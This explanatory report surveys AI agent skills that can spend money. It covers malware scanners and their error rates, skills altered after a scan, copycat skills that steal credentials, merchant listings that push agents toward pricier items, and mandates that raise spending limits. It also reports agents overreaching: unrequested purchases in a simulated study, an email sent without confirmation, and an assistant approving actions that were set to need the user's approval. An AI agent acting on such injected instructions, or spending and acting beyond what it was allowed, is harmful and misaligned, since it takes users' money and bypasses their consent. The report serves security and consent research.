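OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, which covers ClawHub, prohibits "spending/charging tools without clear human approval", listing them with scams and fake invoices. It also prohibits skills with undisclosed private-key requirements. Under the policy, risky actions in permitted automation should include a preview or confirmation.

This is the right rule, but it doesn't define "clear human approval." The phrase could mean that the user must approve every payment, in which case AgentWallet's paid searches would break the rule. But a weekly limit the user set in advance might also be enough. ClawHub only put a warning on AgentWallet and left users to decide whether to install it.

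### Hubs with other scanners, or none

Among the other hubs, skills.sh uses three outside scanners, from Gen, Snyk and Socket, according to Yang and colleagues. All three run on their makers' servers, so researchers cannot examine how they produce their results. A smaller hub, skillmd.com, uses its own scanner as well as NVIDIA's SkillSpector and one from the network company Cisco. SkillsMP and skills.rest have no scanner.

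SkillsMP does not scan its four million or more files, and cost does not explain why. Yang and colleagues estimate that Cisco's scanner with a small open model costs about $0.0004 per skill, which comes to around $1,600 for four million. The most expensive combination they tested, at 55 cents per skill, would cost about $2.2 million. SkillsMP mostly lists skills that authors host elsewhere, so its operators may not consider themselves responsible for them, but users who find a skill there still get no warning.

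Snyk's scanner has the most useful label for consent, a warning that a skill has "direct money access". It gave this warning to Coinbase's skill for sending USDC. The warning describes what the skill can do without accusing its author of anything. Snyk has separate categories for signs of theft or carelessness, such as suspicious downloads, which it rates as critical, and insecure handling of credentials, which it rates as high.

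The money warning should appear on every honest payment skill, so it can't be used to identify thieves. It is still worth keeping because users need to know that a skill can spend money when they decide whether to install it. If a hub counted the warning against a skill, skill authors would have a reason to avoid it. A hub could instead show it next to the skill's name as a neutral fact, much like Android's old heading "Services that cost you money".

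### Counting dangerous skills

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous depend on what researchers count as dangerous. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 listings from skills.rest and SkillsMP in December 2025, two months after skills first appeared. They removed duplicates, very short skills and non-English skills, which left 31,132. They picked out 12,847 candidates with a rule-based scanner and language filters, then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to assess each candidate's full text and scripts.

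Liu and colleagues found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the skills. About half of these skills had only minor faults, such as relying on other software without specifying its exact version. In 5.2% of all the skills, they found a high-severity pattern, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords, which they say strongly suggests malicious intent.

The study's manual check of the 87 riskiest skills gives reason to doubt that, because it found clear signs of malice in only 23. The others behaved dangerously but could have been careless or badly configured. If only about a quarter of the worst cases were clearly malicious, the 5.2% must include many honest skills. Payment skills may well be among them, and none of the study's 14 patterns covers spending the user's money.

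The detector did fairly well in a test on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled. It found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills (82.5%) and wrongly flagged eight others, so 86.7% of its warnings were correct. The test covered weaknesses of any kind, so it provides little evidence of how well the detector finds skills designed to steal.

Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 skills that found 157 malicious ones, about one in 600. When they rechecked those 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious and reclassified the rest as suspicious, risky or harmless. ClawHub in early February was therefore an extreme case. The share of skills counted as malicious can differ a hundredfold depending on the hub, the date and the standard of proof.

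### Misses and false alarms

The best comparison of the scanners is a November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. They tested the four hub scanners whose code is public, and two that no hub uses, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. They ran each scanner that relies on a language model with three different models, so the table gives ranges for those scanners.

| Scanner | Hubs that use it | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
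|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, skillmd.com | 5.8% to 31.3% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 12.5% to 20.2% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | skillmd.com | 4.9% to 11.9% | 16.6% to 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | None | 5.4% to 7.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |

ClawHub's static rules did very badly in this test, but they are only one of the hub's checks. Yang and colleagues tested each scanner separately and did not measure ClawScan's combined verdict, so the table doesn't show how many malicious skills get past ClawHub as a whole. Language models did greatly improve detection. Cisco's scanner caught 36% of the malicious skills without one and at least 88% with one.

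Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 false alarms, and 36% of them concerned access to credentials or other local data. In nearly half of those, the skill was using a service normally. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill for sending its API key to the company that had issued the key. Any skill that pays through a wallet service has to do something similar, so it could be blocked for the same reason.

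Some of these "false" alarms are useful to a person deciding whether to let an agent spend. SkillSpector flagged a trading skill, vibetrader, because it had no risk warnings and did not require confirmation for live trades. Yang and colleagues count this as an error, which is fair in a test of detecting malice, but the warning correctly identified a problem with consent.

The scanners missed harmful skills for a similar reason. Static rules mostly failed to detect the harmful part of a skill. Scanners that used language models usually detected it but didn't block the skill, either because they rated the problem as too minor or because they dismissed it on review. Such cases made up between 64% and 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. Tencent's scanner detected instructions to bias company valuations in a financial-analysis skill, but dismissed them as a compliance matter. Another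 scanner, skill-vetter, classified an instruction to favour one vendor as a quality problem. This is the same kind of harm as money-radar's. A scanner can therefore identify such a scheme and still pass it, because its makers defined danger as stealing data or taking control of the machine.

A skill that fails one scan may also pass the next with no change to its files. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times on 129 skills from real hubs, with the same settings and model. Verdicts varied between runs for 57% of the skills with SkillSpector and 64% with Tencent's scanner. These were hard cases, since other researchers had labelled all the benign skills in the set malicious, and verdicts were steadier on the other datasets.

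Scanners may do worse on real hubs than in these tests. Most of the malicious skills in the study were synthetic, with attacks that researchers had written, and the scanners tended to do worse on real ones. On 154 malicious skills that Yang and colleagues had not used before, skill-vetter missed about 71% with one of the models. Changing the instructions it gave the model helped in most tests. With GPT-5.4, for example, its misses on the new set fell from about 52 to 32.

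The study also excluded real skills that were "suspicious", meaning the researchers could not determine their intent, or "risky", meaning they had a legitimate purpose but could do harm. That makes sense for measuring how well a scanner detects malicious skills. But a wallet skill that spends without asking is risky in this sense, so the error rates are almost no help in judging how hubs handle the skills that raise the hardest questions of consent.

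### What a warning is worth

Even a scanner with a low error rate will mostly flag benign skills if few skills are malicious. Cisco's scanner, using the model that gave its best results, misses 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 17.8% of benign ones. On a hub with 10,000 skills, 5% of them malicious, it would flag about 475 malicious skills and 1,690 benign ones.

Of the 500 malicious skills, it flags about 475 and misses 25. Of the 9,500 benign skills, it flags 1,691. The hub therefore shows about 2,166 warnings, of which 22% are correct.

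The proportion of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how many skills are malicious. About 42% would be correct if 12% of skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, but fewer than 1% would be if one skill in 600 were. The proportion also depends on the scanner. If 5% of skills were malicious, skill-vetter with the same model would miss 35 of them, ten more than Cisco's scanner, but 44% of its warnings would be correct because it flags far fewer benign skills.

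A clean result from Cisco's scanner is better evidence that a skill is safe. In the 5% example, about 7,834 skills pass, and about one in 320 of them is malicious, compared with one in 20 before the scan. This assumes that the scanner's error rates hold on a real hub and that the skill doesn't change after the scan.

ClawHub's scanners produce warnings on a similar scale. Yang and colleagues collected audit reports for about 85,000 skills there and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them and reported at least one problem, however small, in 91.4%. Even if ClawHub still had as many malicious skills as in its worst week, most of the advice against installing would be wrong. ClawHub has good reason to let ClawScan weigh the findings before it shows users a status, because a warning on nearly every skill would soon be as easy to ignore as Android's permission lists.

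### Skills that change after the check

A scanner can only check a skill's contents at the time of the scan. In June 2026, the security company AIR tested this with its own skill, brand-landingpage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR promoted the skill through a popular skill marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. The skill only collected the user's email address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated it safe.

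The package contained nothing harmful for the scanners to find. It sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR changed after the scans. The one-time review failed because it covered only the package, not the instructions that the agent would fetch later. Daily rescans, which ClawHub began in February, would not catch such a change by themselves, because the package's files stay the same. The operator of money-radar had the same kind of control over its product list.

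AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The figure is AIR's own, and a security company benefits from a large one, but the test would have exposed the same weakness with only ten agents.

Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, announced at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that attackers had copied real skills under similar names on skills.sh that summer. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers added malicious code later, to steal credentials. People who bought or stole browser extensions had also waited until users trusted the software before adding malicious code through updates.

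Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* says that the skills were trending on 11 July and were still trending when its researchers noticed them on 1 August. Defenders had caught other malicious packages by the same attacker within two hours. For three weeks, the hub failed to detect the stolen copies and, worse, recommended them to users by displaying them as popular skills.

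By then the site's counter showed more than 1.7 million installs for this group of skills. Zenity describes this as a count of downloads, not victims, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. The number of people who lost credentials is probably far lower, because one person or automated system can install a skill many times and attackers have a reason to inflate a counter that makes their skill trend.

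Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but copies remained on users' machines until someone deleted them. A skill is an ordinary folder, and a hub usually can't remove or disable it after installation, whereas Google could disable the extension The Great Suspender in every Chrome browser. Anyone affected would also have to replace their credentials.

OpenClaw calls audits "strong safety signals" but "not a guarantee", and tells users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe. This is honest, and Google and Apple could say the same of their stores. But it leaves the final judgement to users, and some of OpenClaw's advice is hard to follow. In February it told users always to review the permissions a skill requests, although a skill has no standard way to request permission to spend.

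## What users understand and approve: experiments of 2025 and 2026

When a scan finds no problems, the user still has to decide whether to allow the request. Someone who presses "allow" may not have noticed what the request was, may have noticed without understanding what it permits, or may have understood and agreed. A clearer prompt can help someone who misunderstood the request, but not someone who never noticed what it was.

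There appears to be no published experiment in which people install a skill that can pay for things, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from simulated purchases, from prompts about files, email and personal data, and from programmers' accounts of their own habits.

### Deciding whether to install

The closest thing to such an experiment is a classroom exercise. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes giving three skills to students in two cybersecurity courses and asking whether to install them. Each skill had a harmless script, and the risk lay in its written instructions or settings. One skill, meant to spare the user repeated confirmations during routine maintenance, had the agent treat related follow-up actions as already approved and ask only about obviously unrelated ones. A travel skill could similarly turn a search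 into a booking.

The students knew how to review code, but they needed guidance before they considered what they were authorising the agent to do. The evidence is weak because only 11 of the 22 students completed the surveys, none of the skills involved money, and the exercise was evaluated by its designers. Still, users without security training are unlikely to do better on their own, and many will never open the file.

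*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself. Installing a shopping skill with one command doesn't let users specify whether it may complete purchases or only help with other shopping tasks.

### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on spending. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant attempted 18 actions and described each in plain words, with the amount or recipient. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, meaning that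 they went beyond the task the user had set. Two of the seven were purchases, $12 for travel insurance and $25 for an airport lounge pass. The assistant also had one legitimate purchase to make, a $35 ride to the airport.

Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approve every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
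- **Rules set in advance.** The participant first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

Rules that users set in advance blocked the least overreach in this study, even though they sound like the strongest protection because users decide calmly, before the agent has proposed anything.

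| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

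After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required work under all three designs. Setting rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but did not reliably save time in such a short session.

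### Why people with rules approved more

For spending, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Across all four categories, "ask" accounted for 114 of 140 rules. The group faced 245 overreach actions. Their rules blocked 31 of these, let 15 run and turned 199 into prompts, of which people approved 133. People had therefore pressed "allow" for nine in ten of the overreach actions that went through.

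"Ask" was a sensible choice for money, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride and "do it automatically" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Participants could not set a cap or name a payee. But these coarse options do not fully explain the preference for "ask", because 23 of the 35 also chose it for private information. Every action the assistant attempted there was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, although participants could not have known that in advance.

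This explains why the decisions came back to the participants, but not why they then approved 67% of the overreach they saw. The rate was 40% among people asked to approve every action and 46% with automatic review. Selection explains part of the difference, because people who chose "never" for a category removed their likely refusals from the count, but it can't explain all of it. Even if everyone who did not choose "ask" for money would have refused the lounge pass, 19 of 35 people in the rules group (54%) would still have bought it. The same calculation for the insurance also gives 54%, which is hardly more than the 50% under automatic review.

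Fatigue is a poor explanation for the approval gap between rules and automatic review, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach. Prior attitudes don't explain the gap either. Before the simulated day began, participants said how an assistant should handle eight examples, including an optional add-on or pass they hadn't requested. Adjusting for their answers to the matching examples left the gap almost unchanged, at 19.5 points.

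Several other explanations remain untested. People who have set a rule may feel that they have already done the careful part, and may take a prompt as a sign that the rule is working. A rule about "spending money" might lead them to consider whether $25 is a reasonable amount instead of the more useful question of whether they asked for a lounge pass. Participants with automatic review knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which could have made them suspicious of its prompts. But that wouldn't explain why people who were asked to approve every action, and had no such hint, refused most often. Yan could not isolate a cause because the three designs differed in several ways. Yan proposes varying the wording and timing of prompts in new experiments and asking people for their reasons.

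### Whether approval was a mistake

Participants who approved the lounge pass may have given valid consent. The prompt named the item and the price, they could refuse it without losing anything else, and the approval covered a single payment. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, even if the participant welcomed it. Some of those who bought the insurance may have wanted it. A call to the airport to confirm the flight also counted as overreach, and between 84% and 100% of the people asked about it approved it.

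In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group was asked to approve an action after answering "never" to a matching example before the day began. Participants approved 24 of the 56 actions. They may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case, or they may have given way on a limit they meant to keep; the study can't establish which. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a design restrains the agent.

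The biggest limitation is that the money was imaginary. Participants had little reason to refuse a $25 charge they would never have to pay, so the approval rates may be too high under every design, although this would not obviously favour one design over another. The session covered one scripted day, and participants took about 11 minutes to complete the whole study. Yan, the sole author, both planned the study and analysed the results, but registered the main analysis in advance. The comparison of approval rates was exploratory.

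Yan also assigned only the first participants at random. Later recruits all went into the rules group and made up 19 of its 35 members. In the first wave alone, which had 94 people, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points compared with approving every action and 19.0 compared with automatic review. The late recruits therefore did not create the result, though the first wave's rules group was small, with 16 people.

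### "Always Allow", with limits

People might be more willing to commit to a rule narrower than "spending money". In May 2026, Li, Khabra and colleagues tested this idea in *Options, Not Clicks* with ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The usual prompt offers "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", the last of which covers every later use of the tool. ConLeash offers lasting permissions of limited scope. A user can, for example, allow all searches in a sales folder, and will see a new prompt if the agent tries to search the whole home directory.

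Of the 16 participants, only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Each then completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

The 13.3% is surprisingly low for people who said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. One of the researchers moderated each session by video call, and participants may have been more careful than usual with someone watching. The 46.3% shows that people will accept narrow commitments, but not that they choose good ones. ConLeash offers several lasting options where the usual prompt has one, which alone could raise the figure.

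None of the tasks involved a payment, and ConLeash cannot yet express a time limit such as "allow for today", which a permission to spend would often need. Even so, the result suggests a way around the problem in Yan's study. A person who won't make a general rule about spending may make one about a particular shop when a purchase from it is on the screen.

### Who notices a prompt

Programmers have had more practice with agents' permission requests than most people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every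 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after enough similar requests.

Even these figures probably overstate how careful the respondents are. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% who read the requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom probably had strong views about agents.

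The habit resembles how people treated Android's installation page, which about one user in six looked at. But about three quarters of the practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Payments are consequential and, for most people, infrequent, so a request to make one would probably get more attention than a request to read a file, as long as the prompt made clear that it was for a payment.

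Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. A high approval rate is worrying only if it stays high for requests that people should refuse. In Yan's study, the participants who judged every action approved 94% of the required actions and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones.

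The stronger evidence against prompts is that people avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, a prompt told the user too little. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The same is true of a request to run a payment script.

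### Who understands it

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better prompt helps users judge an agent's requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the sending gives the user no reason to object.

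Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. Those who saw a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. The approval rate was 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original restriction and a log of what the agent had done. It was 24.2% when the prompt arranged those same facts to state the consequence directly. Scores on comprehension questions rose from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the stated consequence.

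Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether stating the consequence helped further, because after adjustment the difference from the plain log could have been zero. Better prompts also had drawbacks. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt and 16 with the shortest, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a purchase. A useful purchase prompt might show the user's own words, "find me a cheap flight", next to the fare the agent is about to pay.

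Even with the best prompt, a quarter of the forbidden requests got through, so misunderstanding may not be the only problem. An earlier experiment on personal data helps to separate misunderstanding from willingness to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with other services. Participants shared data irrelevant to the task about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the service needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't.

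These results show that many people will agree to something they know to be unnecessary. They don't prove that correcting the mistake would halve the sharing, because the two sets of decisions involved different people and different data. Participants were most guarded about money, choosing "always share" for 22% of requests involving finance, compared with 56% for entertainment.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model to predict each person's decisions, partly from their earlier ones, so that an agent could ask less often. The model was right 85.1% of the time. An error rate of about one in seven may be tolerable for sharing a taste in films but is much too high for payments. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that agents shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Otherwise, a user who clicks through prompts just to dismiss them could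 give the agent a standing permission without choosing to.

### The case for asking

Despite the fatigue, people object when an agent takes certain steps without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first. On a scale from one to five, the students rated their wish to be asked first at 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, though most found the email adequate.

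The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. The name is slightly misleading here, because the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. The student objected that an instruction given before the email existed had counted as approval of the finished text. A standing permission to pay has the same weakness, since the user often grants it before there is a price or payee to consider.

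High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. The students were content to let OpenClaw identify the final version of a graded assignment without asking, because they could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want confirmation when an action is irreversible and affects someone other than the user, though they acknowledge that the email and assignment tasks also differed in other ways. A cryptocurrency payment fits that description, and a card payment does to a lesser extent. But nobody in the study bought anything, all the participants were computer science students, and people who say they want prompts may stop reading them carefully after seeing many.

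Yan's results also support asking users for approval, at least when there are few actions to approve. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked more overreach than either of the other groups and took less than two and a half minutes to do it. But they still let through 40% of the overreach in a short session they were paid to attend to, so prompts are an unreliable safeguard even in good conditions. For an occasional purchase, a prompt that shows the amount, the payee and the original request is still worth the interruption.

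### What commercial agents let users choose

Ordinary users may find it hard to make an agent ask before payments but rarely otherwise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, with little explanation of how the model decided.

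ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users for every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without a prompt. In Codex, automatic review was off by default. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, so users could not use it for reading files while keeping prompts for payments.

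Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". This is closer to what a cautious buyer would want, but Claude sometimes approved an action itself under "Needs approval". In one test it created an email draft without asking, and users could rule this out only by blocking the tool. An unwanted draft does little harm, but someone who chose the same setting for a payment tool would reasonably expect to see every payment first. Users of Claude Cowork could not withdraw its access to a folder from within the app.

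The products are closed and change often, so some of these details may already be out of date. The 21 research proposals do not offer a complete alternative either. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and none combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that did not depend on a model's judgement.

The effectiveness of automatic review depends heavily on what the reviewing model checks for. Li and colleagues, who developed ConLeash, replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through Claude Code's automatic mode. It approved 1,428 of 1,435 actions and caught only six of the 291 that the researchers judged to go beyond what the user had already allowed. The comparison favours ConLeash because they designed it to detect such actions, whereas Claude Code's automatic mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves.

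The reviewing model in Yan's study had a description of the user's task, and it referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. A system that blocked everything the model referred would have stopped the lounge pass and the insurance every time, but it would also have stopped the $35 ride to the airport, which the user had asked for.

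## Limits enforced outside the skill, September 2025 to November 2026

A spending limit protects someone who misreads a prompt only if neither that person nor the agent has to apply it. If a card issuer declines every charge over $100, it will block a $300 purchase even when a skill directed the agent to the $300 version or the cardholder pressed "allow" without looking. Several wallet skills from early 2026 had no such limit. Their confirmation rules were only instructions to the model, and an agent using AgentWallet could change its own spending policy.

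Since September 2025, companies and researchers have worked on limits enforced by the program running the agent, the company that issues the card, or the blockchain that moves the money. The designs differ in how much they fix about a payment (the payee, amount, time and purpose) and in when the user is asked to agree.

### A permission list that blocks

Skills lack the system-enforced list of permissions that Android apps have always had. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one in *SkillGuard*. Every skill would include a manifest, as Chrome extensions do. The manifest would name the capabilities the skill needs, such as reading files or sending data to a website, and mark each as allowed, denied or subject to the user's confirmation. The agent program invokes SkillGuard before each tool call. SkillGuard works out which capability the call needs and checks it against the permissions in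 force for that session. If the manifest omits the capability, or the call breaks a condition such as staying inside the project folder, SkillGuard blocks the call or asks the user.

Shell commands are harder to check, because one command can start a script that does almost anything. SkillGuard has a second model read the command and the scripts it refers to, list the capabilities they need, and check those as well. In one of the paper's examples, someone has added a "backup" script to a skill for editing Word documents, and the script sends the document to an outside server. The manifest covers reading and writing files but not posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

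When SkillGuard prompts the user, they can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session stops repeated prompts but keeps the manifest's original conditions, so the skill doesn't gain any more access.

Pan and colleagues used three coding agents to test the design on 50 skills, each in a safe version and in versions with malicious instructions added. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions. Successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 in 300 runs. The test assumed that the user approves every confirmation request for a declared permission, so the researchers describe the result as a lower bound on the protection. Actual protection may be close to that bound, since people tend to approve such requests.

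Most of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill legitimately had. A skill allowed to send email, for instance, can also forward the whole inbox. SkillGuard has the same weakness with money. Its 21 kinds of protected object include files, secrets and external services, but not payments, payees or amounts. It could stop a document skill from calling a wallet service, but a shopping skill would have to declare that capability, and SkillGuard would then let it pay anyone any amount. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting which web addresses a skill can contact. This would limit which wallet service a skill can use, but not whom the service pays.

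Enforcing a manifest would at least make authors who declare too little fix their declarations, since their skills would otherwise stop working. It would also bring back the old incentive to declare too much.

### A card for one purchase

Stripe enforces the limit through the payment credentials it gives the agent. As Stripe product manager Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a user first connects an agent to Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. To buy something, the agent sends Link a request describing the purchase. Link notifies the user, who approves the request on Link's website or in its phone app. Link gives the agent a one-time card number or a payment token only after this approval, and can restrict that credential to a particular amount, currency and merchant. The agent never receives the user's own card details.

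Link's design lets the agent spend only what the user approved. A card restricted to $40 at one shop can't pay for a $400 purchase at another, even if a skill misdirects the agent a minute after the approval. This is an improvement on a card saved in the browser, but it doesn't help a user who misreads $400 as $40 in the request, because Link then issues a card for $400.

Some parts of that request also deserve more trust than others. Link can enforce the amount and the merchant, but if those match, the card works for any items. The agent supplies the explanation of what the purchase is for, and a skill that has misdirected the agent may have shaped that explanation too.

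At launch, Link required users to approve every request. Stripe planned to let them set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. That would spare users many prompts, but they would be giving standing permission instead of consenting to each payment. In Yan's experiment, the participants who set rules in advance blocked the least overreach.

### Mandates with the user present and absent

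In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for shopping agents, merchants and payment companies. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and on what terms. Its security document treats every agent as a potential attacker and says that preventing malicious text from influencing an agent is infeasible. The protocol is therefore meant to limit the damage a misdirected agent can do.

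*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2 of AP2, which Google released in April 2026. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment. The user approves both on a screen that no language model controls, which AP2 calls a trusted surface.

If the user is present throughout, the process has five steps:

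1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The trusted surface shows the user the contents of both mandates, and the user approves them.
3. Both signed mandates include a fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can apply the payment approval to a different cart.
4. The company that holds the user's payment methods checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token limited to that purchase.
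5. The merchant confirms that the checkout is the one it signed, then takes the payment.

Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user approves "open" mandates in advance. These set conditions, such as a price range and a list of permitted sellers, and name the key of the agent that may use them. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs the final mandates with that key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the cart meets the user's conditions. For example, a user could have an agent buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, but only from the venue and for no more than $150.

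When the user is present, AP2 obtains consent to one payment, for a known cart at a known price. When the user is absent, it obtains a standing permission, which is fairly precise if its conditions are complete. But the protocol doesn't supply those conditions. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that of Google's two sample agents, the one for present users creates mandates with no conditions. The accompanying software treats an empty list of conditions as one that nothing can violate. The sample agent for absent users does set a price range and a list of sellers.

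The omission matters less when the user sees the final price, but it removes a safeguard for users who misread that price. Developers also tend to build on sample code, so a field left empty in a sample could easily stay empty in a product.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone used a particular key to sign particular data, and that the data has not changed since. Aviv and colleagues examined what AP2 leaves unprotected before the signing and listed 48 threats. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment and demonstrated all eight on their own test system, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. Their results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would.

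In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The open mandate the user signs allows $80 and doesn't restrict the seller. The screen presents the higher figure as headroom for the checkout, and the part of the agent that should have flagged the increase accepts the merchant's explanation. The agent later buys the camera for $80. Every signature is valid, and the purchase meets every condition in the mandate.

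The missing check is a comparison of the mandate with the user's original request, made by something other than a language model. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate allows any seller, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. The warning about sellers is especially useful because users can easily overlook a missing restriction when nothing on the screen mentions it.

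A signature also doesn't prove that the person it identifies gave the approval, because anyone else who has obtained the key can produce a signature that looks the same. It doesn't prove that the screen showed the terms that the key signed either, since AP2 depends on whoever builds the trusted surface to display them accurately.

Even if the screen shows the purchase accurately and the key is secure, nothing checks the agent's choice of product. Merchants write their own product descriptions, and Louck and colleagues found that a factual claim in a listing could lead an agent to pick a more expensive item than it otherwise would. This happened in 73.3% of trials with a model from the Google line that AP2's sample agents use. The resulting cart matched the listing, so it passed AP2's checks. Louck and colleagues propose flagging any spending that the user's signed request did not authorise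 and asking the user to confirm it. If the user has stated a budget, the agent can check the spending against that instead of asking.

### Permissions that a blockchain enforces

On a card network, the issuer can check a charge against the card's limits before the money moves. A blockchain has no issuer to do this. The program that manages a token such as USDC checks only the fields in the message that the user's wallet signed, and it has no access to the mandate. Any limit missing from the signed message will be followed only if whoever holds the message is honest.

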